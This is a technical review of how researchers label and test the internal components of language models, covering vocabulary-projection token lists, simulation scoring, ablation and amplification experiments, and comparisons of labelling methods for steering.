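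GPT-3 was also very sensitive to the mix of examples in the prompt. Too many examples with a theme led it to invent themes for meaningless lists, and too many without one led it to reject every list. If one example was about fire, it sometimes gave fire as the theme of every list. Asking it several times didn't help, because it tended to repeat the same wrong answer. The second prompt filtered out many invented themes but also some sensible ones, and Millidge and Black suspected that the final labels still overstated how much was interpretable.

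GPT-3 is old, and a current model would interpret the lists better. But a model that has learned more associations may also be able to connect more unrelated words, so one still has to measure how often it reports a theme in random lists. Millidge and Black projected random matrices and saw no meaningful lists, but they judged these by eye. To interpret GPT-3's pass rate, one needs the share of random lists that would have passed both prompts. If 30% of them passed, and every list with a real theme passed, a pass rate of 75% would mean that only 64% of the directions had a real theme.

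Millidge and Black also edited the weights. To delete a direction, they subtracted its term from the matrix:

M′ = M − s_i u_i v_iᵀ.

One attention head in layer 22 has a direction with a token list about fire and another with a list about ice. On a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire", deleting the fire direction lowered that word's log-probability much more than deleting other directions did, and deleting the ice direction raised it. A single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, probably because many components contribute to each prediction.

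This is encouraging evidence that such lists can reflect what a direction does, but it doesn't test GPT-3's labels. GPT-3 labeled MLP directions, while the edited directions came from an attention head whose token lists the researchers had interpreted themselves. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the matrix can also turn their vectors into mixtures of each other, so a label may describe an arbitrary blend. Researchers have still continued with the approach. *Beyond Components* splits heads and MLP layers into singular directions to study standard tasks, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes the decomposition as a less compute-intensive alternative to sparse autoencoders.

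### Testing a label against the list

Researchers can compare a model's label with one a person writes for the same tokens, but human labels are not a firm standard. Millidge and Black found their own labels debatable and sometimes preferred GPT-3's. Researchers can also give the labeller a problem with a known answer. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), describe such a test for SASC, a method that labels any function that assigns a number to a text. SASC's developers built artificial scoring functions around themes such as sarcasm, and SASC recovered 88% of the themes. With a lot of added noise, or less text, it recovered about 67%. A researcher could run a similar test on token lists by mixing words from a known category with random tokens.

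Labels for real components can be tested on held-out tokens. The labeller gets half of a component's promoted tokens. A second model, the judge, gets the label but not those tokens, and has to pick the other half out of a mixture with distractors. Suppose the hidden half for Geva and colleagues' food-and-drink neuron is "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", and the distractors are seven unrelated nouns. Given the label "drinks", the judge might choose the first four and "bar", which finds five of the seven without a mistake. Given the label "nouns", it would choose all fourteen words, so it would find all seven hidden tokens but half of its choices would be wrong.

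The test therefore penalises both narrow and broad labels, if the score counts both kinds of error. Success shows very little when the judge only has to find a spelling variant of a token the labeller has seen, such as "coffee" for "Coffee". As in word intrusion, the distractors should come from other components' lists. Even a perfect score would show only that the label fits the list.

### Testing a label against text

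The best-known way to score a label, simulation scoring, doesn't use the token list. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI developed it for activation-based descriptions in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most, with the activation at each token. GPT-4 wrote a short description. A simulator, also GPT-4, then used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

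Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on "dog", 6 on "cat" and 0 on the other words in "My dog chased the cat". Given the label "pets", a simulator might predict 9 for both animals and 0 elsewhere. The label's score, the correlation between predicted and actual activations, would then be 0.98. The label "nouns" would lead to the same predictions and the same score. If we add the sentence "The tax was due on Monday", on which the neuron stays at 0, a simulator given "nouns" would wrongly predict activity on "tax" and "Monday". The score for "nouns" over both sentences would fall to 0.62, while "pets" would score 0.99.

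Whether scoring penalises a vague label depends on the text used. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) score each label on 20 strongly activating passages and add five random ones to penalise broad labels. Random text doesn't expose every broad label, though. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but few random passages contain "stop", so they would rarely reveal the error. EleutherAI concludes that simulation scoring favours labels that cover all of a feature's activations over labels that exclude everything else.

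*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests the scores for this problem by extending a correct label to unrelated inputs until only half of the inputs it covers are right. If a score hardly drops, it can't be used to distinguish a correct label from one that is too generic. In the example above, "nouns" is too generic, and the correlation shows this only after the second sentence. Broad labels have also scored well in practice. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the top-scoring labels from the OpenAI project and found a precision of 0.64, so more than a third of the inputs that fitted a label did not activate the neuron.

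Few labels in that project scored well. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. Choi and colleagues later labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their labels averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels that people wrote for a sample of those neurons. They used a different simulator and different text from OpenAI, so the gain over OpenAI's scores doesn't come from better labels alone.

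Much of Choi and colleagues' pipeline is designed to cope with an unreliable labeller. They found that label quality varied considerably with the contents of the prompt, that one solved example worked better than several, and that marking the active words worked better than listing a number for each token. They therefore varied the prompt, collected 25 labels for each neuron and kept the one with the highest score. Collecting only one label could have left a neuron in the last layer with either "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, or a label listing word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86.

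A high simulation score is still little evidence about a token list, and a good label for the list can score low. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne studied an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B that prepares the model for a next word related to applications, which is how their human experts described it. This description scored 55% in a detection test, where a judge uses the label to decide which passages activate the feature. An automatic label that described the feature's inputs scored 85.5%, although Parkhamchuk and Payne consider it wrong about what the feature does.

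Parkhamchuk and Payne also checked 50 automatic labels by hand and rejected 19. Seven of those described the inputs of features that were about the output. They then built an AI agent that could amplify features and look at their promoted tokens, but it seldom used these tools because the results didn't raise its score. Over 27 features, the experts' labels averaged 58% on detection, against 81% for the agent's and 85% for the standard pipeline's. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the test penalises careful labels. That is plausible for features that concern the output, but some of the experts' labels may also have been too complicated for the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, to apply.

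*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a similar example from Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron adds the token "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Choi and colleagues' label for the neuron doesn't mention John.

Bills and colleagues also proposed ablation scoring, which brings in the model's output. They replace a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. They compare this with the change when the neuron is stuck at its average activation:

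ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation).

If the average activation changes the output by 0.010 and the simulated activations change it by 0.004, the score is 0.6. This score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation instead.

Ablation scoring uses the label only to predict the neuron's activations, so it doesn't test whether the label describes what the neuron promotes. The list of promoted tokens comes from the neuron's writing vector, which is still taken from the network's own weights. A label could therefore get a perfect score without naming any token on that list.

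| Test | What the label has to match | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | a person's label for the same tokens | the list |
| Held-out tokens | unseen tokens from the list, among distractors | the list |
| Simulation or detection | activations on text | when the component fires |
| Ablation scoring | activations on text, with errors weighted by their effect on the output | when the component fires |

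### Recent scores

In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues), which reports far better results for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

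Comparing against random text makes it hard to tell whether a label is too broad. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado. The label "places in the American West" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones nearly as well as "Colorado" would, and only passages about Utah or Nevada would show the difference. An accuracy of 95% can also mean many false positives when a neuron is rarely active. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages, then out of 10,000 passages it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495.

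The study's other main score is a version of ablation scoring. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting simulated activations in its place repairs some of that damage. Tigges and colleagues report that the simulations repair 73% of the damage that can be repaired. This ceiling can be smaller than the total damage. They simulate neurons where activations are strong, so even perfect predictions would leave out the effect of weaker activations, which is probably why there is a ceiling. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation would reduce it by 0.08. A score of 73% then means that the description reduces the loss by about 0.058, or 58% of the total damage. Without knowing the ceiling, one can't convert the 73% into a share of all the damage.

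Concentrating on strong activations is reasonable for this model, since the loss rose by only 2.9% when Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run. It may be less reasonable elsewhere, as Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour they wanted to explain depended on activations below the top range, where their labels might not apply. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the weaker activations of SAE features looked much noisier than the strongest ones and made up over 98% of the total.

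By its most generous measure, the 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* contrasts this with an estimate that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, and Cammarata says the newer one depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Even so, the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain, and tests by Tigges and colleagues support the view that short descriptions can now predict a good deal of what makes neurons fire.

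### The choice of dataset

The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that Goodfire's results depend on the texts it studied. Researchers want to understand models largely to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so a description should also hold on unusual inputs. The post suggests testing on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strings known to make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also proposes that, at minimum, a description should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

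The post reports no experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the descriptions fail. Earlier work still gives reasons to take that gap seriously. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even its high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation rather than the mechanism behind it. Choi and colleagues combined a million chatbot conversations with web text to bring out a wider range of behaviour, which reduces the problem but can't cover inputs nobody has collected.

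A label written from a token list avoids part of this objection. The list comes from the weights alone, so it doesn't depend on which texts a researcher collects, and it can include tokens that a neuron promotes only in rare situations. But the choice of text matters again when researchers test whether the component changes the output as the label suggests.

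## How do ablation and amplification test a token list?

Researchers can test a token list by altering the component and measuring how the logits change. If "dog", "puppy" and "cat" head the list, removing the component should lower their logits and amplifying it should raise them, and both changes should be larger than those for unrelated tokens. The test needs no label because it compares the tokens' scores in the list with their measured logit changes. The result depends on how researchers intervene and compare the numbers, and some choices make agreement almost certain in advance.

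### The procedure

1. Fix the list, including its length, before looking at any effects.
2. Choose inputs on which the component is active.
3. Run the model on each input twice, once as usual and once with the component altered.
4. Record the change in every token's logit.
5. Compare the listed tokens with control tokens that are about as common and are written in a similar way, but come from elsewhere in the ranking.

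Fixing the length of the token list before the test prevents a researcher from settling on 10 tokens after seeing that 30 would have failed. Using inputs that activate the component matters most for ablation, since setting an inactive component to zero changes nothing. Control tokens are necessary because almost any disturbance moves some logits, and common tokens may move more than rare ones regardless of what the component does.

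Logits measure the effect of an ablation or amplification better than probabilities do. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that most effects add up roughly linearly in logits, while probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when measured by probability than by the difference between two logits.

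*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early, informal test in which removing a feature for apostrophes mainly lowered the logit of the "s" that follows. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ran a much larger version on eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, they sampled 100 SAE features whose top tokens resembled one another. For each feature, they took the text that activates it most, cut the text off where the activation peaks, set the feature to zero there and recorded the change in the logit of the first token on the feature's list. As a control, they removed another feature active at the same position, with a writing vector of nearly the same length but no coherent list.

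In Liu and Deng's test, removing a feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing a control feature did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This is good evidence that the features affect their top tokens. However, Liu and Deng measured the size of the change but not its direction, so a feature that suppressed its own top token would have counted as a success. The controls were also other features rather than other tokens, so the test doesn't show whether removing a feature affected its top token more than the rest of the vocabulary.

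### What to put in the component's place

An ablation has to replace the component's activation with something, and the prediction depends on the replacement. From the algebra in McGrath and colleagues' paper, the predicted direct effect on a token is

predicted change = (a′ − a) · s / σ,

where a is the natural activation, a′ the replacement, s the token's score for an activation of 1, and σ the frozen divisor of the final normalisation. In the toy example a and σ are both 1, so setting the activation to zero should lower "dog" by 4.

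**Zero ablation** sets a′ to 0. It is simple, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, which may take the model well outside its normal range of activations. This is less of a concern for SAE features, which are inactive on most inputs.

**Mean ablation** replaces the component's activation with its average over some set of texts. If the toy component's average were 0.8, the predicted falls would shrink to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, a fifth of their size. Mean ablation removes only what varies between the texts, so if a neuron promotes nouns about equally on every text in the set, it leaves that promotion in place, and the nouns on a correct list will seem unaffected.

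**Resample ablation** replaces an activation with the one from another, randomly chosen input and averages the results over many draws. McGrath and colleagues consider it probably the most principled option, because every replacement is a value the model actually produced. But it is noisy, and they saw large differences between draws even though they drew from 15 alternative prompts for each ablation.

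Mean and resample ablation can also give different results. Suppose a component has an activation of 0 on half of all inputs and 2 on the other half, and a later neuron responds only when the activation is above 1.5. Mean ablation always inserts 1, so the later neuron never responds. Resample ablation inserts 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the neuron responds half the time.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much the choice of replacement value matters. They distinguished two ways an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information the model was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that harms the model's predictions least.

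Li and Janson replaced the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small with the constant that damaged predictions least. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. All of these replacements delete the same information, so most of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later layers. Li and Janson measured overall damage to the predictions, not the logits of listed tokens, but there is little reason to expect those tokens to be unaffected. A list that has passed only a zero-ablation test therefore needs a second test with another replacement.

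SAE features need an extra precaution because the autoencoder reconstructs the stream imperfectly, so passing activations through it changes the output even when no feature is altered. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, therefore compute the reconstruction error first, set the feature to zero, and add the error back. This is equivalent to subtracting the feature's contribution from the stream.

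### Adding, clamping and position

One can amplify a component by adding a fixed multiple of its writing vector to the stream, which changes every position by the same amount. One can also clamp the component's activation at a fixed value, in which case the change depends on the original activation. Clamping at 10 raises an activation of 0 by 10 and an activation of 8 by 2, and it lowers an activation of 12.

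*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) points out that clamping a feature to a fixed value can also have an overwhelming effect in one context and a trivial effect in another. The paper instead sets the chosen feature to a multiple of the largest feature activation at that point. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, similarly scale the amount they add in proportion to the strongest feature's activation.

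Researchers must also choose which token positions to intervene on. A token list describes a component's effect on the next token at the position where the component writes, so changing only that position gives the cleanest test. If they change all positions, attention heads can carry the altered signals forward, and the measured effect then includes contributions that the list does not describe. Researchers still change many positions when they want to see the effect on longer text. Paulo and colleagues, for example, intervene at the last token of the prompt and at every generated token.

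Gur-Arieh and colleagues use amplification to produce a second token list, which they call TokenChange. They clamp a feature while the model reads 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, average each token's logit change over all passages and positions, and keep the tokens whose logits changed most. One can compare this measured list directly with the projected one. However, the feature would be inactive in most random passages without clamping, so the measured list may not reflect what the feature does in its usual contexts.

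### How strong an amplification

If two components receive the same amplification, one may barely affect the output while the other ruins it. To make tests comparable, researchers match the size of the change in the output, which they usually measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the original next-token distribution and Q the altered one,

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log[P(t) / Q(t)].

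The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It becomes large when tokens that were likely before the intervention become very unlikely after it. The table shows the toy component at several activations, with each of the five tokens starting at 20% and normalisation again ignored.

| Activation | dog | puppy | cat | the | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
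| 0.5 | 38% | 29% | 23% | 8% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 49% | 30% | 18% | 2.5% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 9% | 0.2% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 0.0% | 6.93 |

A component with scores a tenth as large as the toy component's would cause a KL of only 0.02 at an activation of 1, and would need an activation of 10 to match the toy component's KL of 1.20. Comparing the two at equal activations would make the weaker component's list look wrong, even though the components differ only in scale.

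Paulo and colleagues give another reason for matching. A strong enough intervention can force the model to produce the same output every time, which is easy to describe but reveals little about the component. They search for the strength that brings the average KL over a set of prompts within 10% of a target. Gur-Arieh and colleagues match KL at four increasing levels. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) calibrates the strength separately for each method, task and direction, and compares methods at preset KL values.

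Bhalla and colleagues instead match interventions by how far they move the model's internal vector. This is less suitable for testing token lists because a component can write a long vector in directions that hardly affect the output.

Liu and Deng's controls were much weaker interventions than the features they tested, with a median KL about 20 to 750 times smaller, depending on the layer. This may be partly because Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the writing vectors but not the activations. Each tested feature was at its peak activation, while its control only had to be active. Some of the gap in logit changes may therefore reflect the controls' smaller writes, not just their less meaningful token lists.

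Matching KL doesn't ensure that the chosen level is sensible. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) treats a KL of 12 or more as a sign that the output is too disrupted for any target to survive. All seven of its successful interventions were below that limit, but so were twelve failures. A component with little influence on the output may also need an extreme activation to reach the chosen KL, so components matched on KL can be at very different distances from their normal activity.

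The toy table also shows why a researcher should test several strengths. As strength increases, "dog" becomes steadily more likely, but "cat" peaks early and then falls below its starting probability, even though its logit keeps rising. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that most tokens behave like "cat" in a simplified model and observed the same pattern in eleven real models. They amplified directions for concepts such as "evil", computed from the difference between average activations on two sets of text. Most of the related tokens they tracked peaked in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. Someone who tested only a high strength and looked at probabilities could wrongly conclude that the direction suppresses most of its own tokens.

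Arad and colleagues amplified a feature in a Gemma-2 model whose token list consists of variants of "hair". With weak amplification, the model's continuation of "She saw" didn't change. At a well-chosen strength, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess. With strong amplification, it repeated "hair" over and over.

### Measuring agreement

After the runs, a researcher has a predicted and a measured change for every token. Four common ways to compare them are

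- the correlation between predicted and measured changes
- the top-k overlap, or how many of the k listed tokens are also among the k that changed most
- the slope of the regression line, which gives the measured change per unit of predicted change
- the mean change of the listed tokens minus that of the controls.

Suppose that an ablation of the toy component in an earlier layer gives these results:

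| Token | Predicted fall | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 1.0 |
| puppy | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| cat | 3 | 0.9 |
| the | 1 | 1.2 |
| tax | −2 | −0.1 |

A researcher could draw either of two conclusions from this experiment, depending on the measure used. The correlation between predicted and measured changes is 0.74, and two of the three listed tokens are among the three that fell most ("the", "dog" and "cat"). From these results, a researcher could conclude that the list agrees with the causal effect. But the slope is only 0.15, so a predicted fall of 1 corresponds to a measured fall of 0.15. The pets fell by 0.9 on average and the two controls by 0.55, a difference of 0.35, while the predicted difference is 4. From the size of the changes, a researcher could conclude that the predicted effect is mostly absent.

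Both reports would be accurate, because the first two measures ignore the size of the effect. Those two measures are also weaker evidence than they seem in this example. The correlation depends entirely on the token "tax" and is −0.76 without it. Two matches out of three are unremarkable, since three tokens chosen at random from the five would include at least two of the pets 70% of the time.

Two random sets of 30 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would share only 0.02 tokens on average, though tokens with similar unembedding rows will raise this figure. A correlation over the whole vocabulary mostly reflects the tens of thousands of tokens that aren't on the list, so it can be high even if the top 30 tokens respond to something else, and low even if all 30 respond as predicted.

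The slope is the most informative single number here, but it requires a prediction in the right units. A published token list usually comes from a normalised vector and omits the component's activation, so its scores can be too large or too small by any factor. The prediction therefore has to come from the formula given earlier, with the actual change in activation and divisor. Correlation and overlap don't need this on a single input, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes neither.

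The measured falls in the toy example average 0.76, but lowering every logit by 0.76 would not change the probabilities. To remove this kind of shared shift, McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit before they measure anything. Taking the difference between listed and control tokens also cancels the shift, and this difference is the most direct measure of whether the component promotes these tokens in particular. It is best to report it with the slope, so that readers can see whether the list was right and how much of the predicted effect appeared.

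### When agreement is automatic

A list from the last layer can hardly fail this test, because no later layer can alter the neuron's effect. If the divisor stays the same, removing a neuron from the last MLP lowers each token's logit by exactly a · s / σ, the predicted amount. The correlation and slope are then both 1 and the overlap is complete, even for a random writing vector whose list is meaningless.

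The only room for disagreement comes from the divisor. If removing the component changes it from σ to σ′, a token with an original logit of L changes by

−a · s / σ′ + (σ/σ′ − 1) · L.

The second term depends on what the model was already predicting, not on the list. If the divisor falls from 2.0 to 1.8, a token's logit rises from 10 to 11.1 even if the component's score for that token is zero. This term is small for most single neurons, but it is the main effect of the entropy neurons described earlier.

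Comparing the projection with a measured direct effect is almost as weak a test, whatever the layer, because a direct effect holds the later layers fixed. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) made this comparison for three neurons in a late MLP layer that help the model choose a plausible later year. The two methods gave essentially the same pattern and differed only in magnitude. This supports the usual shortcuts with normalisation, but it doesn't test how the rest of the model responds.

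The test is more informative in earlier layers, where a slope near 1 is evidence about the model because algebra no longer guarantees it. In Liu and Deng's results for Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the tested features won every comparison at layers 35 and 40, and the median logit change rose from 0.8 at layer 20 to 7.1 at layer 40. The 92% win rate at layer 5 is lower but arguably more informative, because 36 later layers could have undone the effect.

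Very strong amplification, in any layer, also makes the output match the token list automatically. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that if one adds an ever larger multiple of a vector v at every position, the model's logits converge to W_U · norm(v), the formula for the token list, whatever the prompt. Each later layer normalises its input, so its output stays bounded while the added vector keeps growing, and eventually only the added vector matters. When a model repeats "hair" endlessly, its output is close to a printout of the list. This shows that the multiplication was done correctly, but not that the component promotes "hair" at any activation the model would reach by itself.

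### When ablation and amplification disagree

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for the model's output on an input where the component is active. Amplification tests whether extra activity is enough to produce an effect, often on inputs where the component would otherwise be inactive. *How to use and interpret activation patching* draws a similar distinction for experiments that swap activations between two prompts, and warns that the two directions of swapping are not symmetric. A token list can pass one test and fail the other.

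Saturation is one reason ablation and amplification can have effects of different sizes. Suppose a later neuron passes on the toy component's signal, but the neuron's response levels off once the component's activation reaches 1. If the component's natural activation is 1, ablation removes the whole signal, while doubling the activation adds nothing through that neuron.

When components are redundant, amplification can reveal an effect that ablation misses. If two components feed the same later neuron and either is enough to drive it fully, removing one when both are active changes nothing, but amplifying one when both are inactive produces the full effect. Self-repair also shrinks the effect of an ablation.

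Amplification can also push a component outside its normal range, where later layers may react in ways they never would on ordinary text. Another feature in Arad and colleagues' paper has a list of variants of "primary" and fires on that word in the input. Moderate amplification didn't noticeably steer the text towards its list. Strong amplification made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature affected the output through later layers that used its signal as information about the input, and "school" was not among the top tokens on its list.

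## Do token lists predict what amplifying a feature does?

People who want to steer a model usually choose a feature by its activation-based description. To make the model talk about dogs, they look for a feature labelled "dogs" and amplify it. This works only if the inputs that make a feature fire also indicate what the feature does to the output, and early tests suggested that they often don't. Researchers then asked whether labels written from token lists predict the effect better. These labels do better than activation-based ones for some models and worse for others, and labels that draw on both usually do best.

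### Two early warnings

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested the labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL's neurons in the OpenAI project. They used tasks that the model solves perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They ran the model on this prompt but replaced a neuron's activation with the one it has when the year in the prompt is 2000. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should output 2001 instead of 2024. They did this for groups of neurons and counted how often the output changed as expected.

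On most tasks, the neurons with the highest-scoring labels for a concept did no better than random neurons. Labels about numbers were the one exception. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept did much better, and in the first layer the best 20% of them accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. So the model had neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the labels mostly failed to identify them. These results provide little evidence about token lists, which Huang and colleagues didn't test. A neuron can promote year tokens without carrying the year from the prompt to the answer.

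A year later, Paulo and colleagues proposed a score for labels that describe a feature's effect. A model writes some text normally and some with the feature amplified. A second model, the scorer, reads each text, and the score measures how much more probable the label becomes:

intervention score = average log P(label | steered text) − average log P(label | normal text).

If the scorer gives the label "pets" a probability of 0.1% after normal text and 0.8% after steered text, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. Such a score is useful for features whose effects are easier to describe than their inputs. For example, amplifying one feature in Gemma-2-9B makes the model write words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Paulo and colleagues think such features may be common in very capable models. Describing when a feature activates can require retracing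 much of the model's computation, while its effect on the text may still be a simple pattern.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the intervention score correlated negatively with several scores based on activating inputs, though Arad and colleagues describe the correlation as weak. Even a weak negative correlation is a problem for anyone who chooses which features to steer by how well their labels predict activations.

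### Three sources for a label

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels from three sources on 9,600 SAE features and 2,560 neurons:

- **MaxAct** uses the texts that activate the feature most, which is the standard approach.
- **VocabProj** uses the token list from a vocabulary projection.
- **TokenChange** uses the measured list from the previous section, made of the tokens whose logits change most under clamping.

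The SAE features came from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small, and the neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, apart from some activation-based ones that the researchers took from public collections. The researchers also combined sources in two ways, by putting the raw evidence from several sources into a single labelling prompt and by joining the finished labels together.

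Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that labelling every MLP feature in Gemma-2-2B takes about 140 times as much computation with MaxAct as with VocabProj, and about 390 times as much as with TokenChange. They assume a small sample of 25,000 texts for MaxAct, and a larger sample would widen the gap.

### The two tests

The input test checks whether a label predicts when the feature fires. Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the feature's average peak activation is higher on the first five.

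The output test checks whether the label describes what amplification does. The researchers clamp the feature while the model continues three short openings, such as "I think" and "We", for up to 25 tokens. They use four clamping values, matched by KL divergence, so each feature yields 12 texts. They do the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini then reads the label and the three sets of texts and tries to pick the amplified feature's set. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

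The output test is hard partly because the interventions are mild, with a KL of 0.25 or 0.5, which is about what the toy component causes at an activation of 0.5. Two of the four clamping values are also negative, and an SAE feature never has a negative activation in normal use, so half of the judge's evidence may have nothing to do with the label. For a label that mentions urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions, the model wrote about an epidemic, a public health emergency and a crisis with positive values, but about film sequels and software instructions with negative ones.

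The test is lenient in that the competing texts come from random features, so a vague label can succeed. For example, the label "animals" would be enough to pick out texts about dogs if the other two sets were about tax and football.

### What the output test found

The table gives the percentage of features for which the judge picked the right texts. "Residual" features come from autoencoders trained on the residual stream, and "MLP" features from autoencoders trained on MLP layer outputs.

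| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three labels joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.2 |
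| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 44.6 |

VocabProj doesn't consistently beat MaxAct on this test, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that both it and TokenChange outperform MaxAct across all models and feature types. VocabProj clearly wins for Gemma's residual features and for the neurons, narrowly wins for GPT-2's MLP features, and clearly loses for Llama's residual features, by 7.6 points. In the other three groups, the difference is within the margin of error. Averaged over all seven groups, MaxAct scores 45.8%, VocabProj 47.6% and TokenChange 49.1%. A token list is therefore on average about as good a guide to steering as the activating inputs, and takes a small fraction of the compute, but it isn't reliably better.

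The absolute scores are less encouraging. If the judge either recognises the right texts or guesses among the three sets, a score of 56.5% means that it recognised about 35% of the features and guessed some of the rest correctly. On this assumption, the judge recognised between 6% (Gemma, MLP) and 46% (Llama, residual) of features from their VocabProj labels. A good token list could still fail this test, because the labeller might misread it, the intervention might be too weak to show in 25 tokens, or the judge might miss a pattern that is there.

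Joining all three labels gave the highest score of any method in four of the seven groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that short, separate descriptions are easier to match to a text than one long description. The test format probably helps too, because a joined label gives the judge three chances to find a match, and a wrong part does little harm unless it fits one of the random features. For the neurons, VocabProj alone scored highest.

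Showing the labeller more evidence didn't always help. For Gemma's residual features, labels written from both the token list and the activating inputs scored 52.0%, while labels written from the token list alone scored 56.5%. The labeller may have relied more on the inputs when the two disagreed.

### What the input test found

| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | MaxAct and TokenChange in one prompt |
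|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 65.8 |
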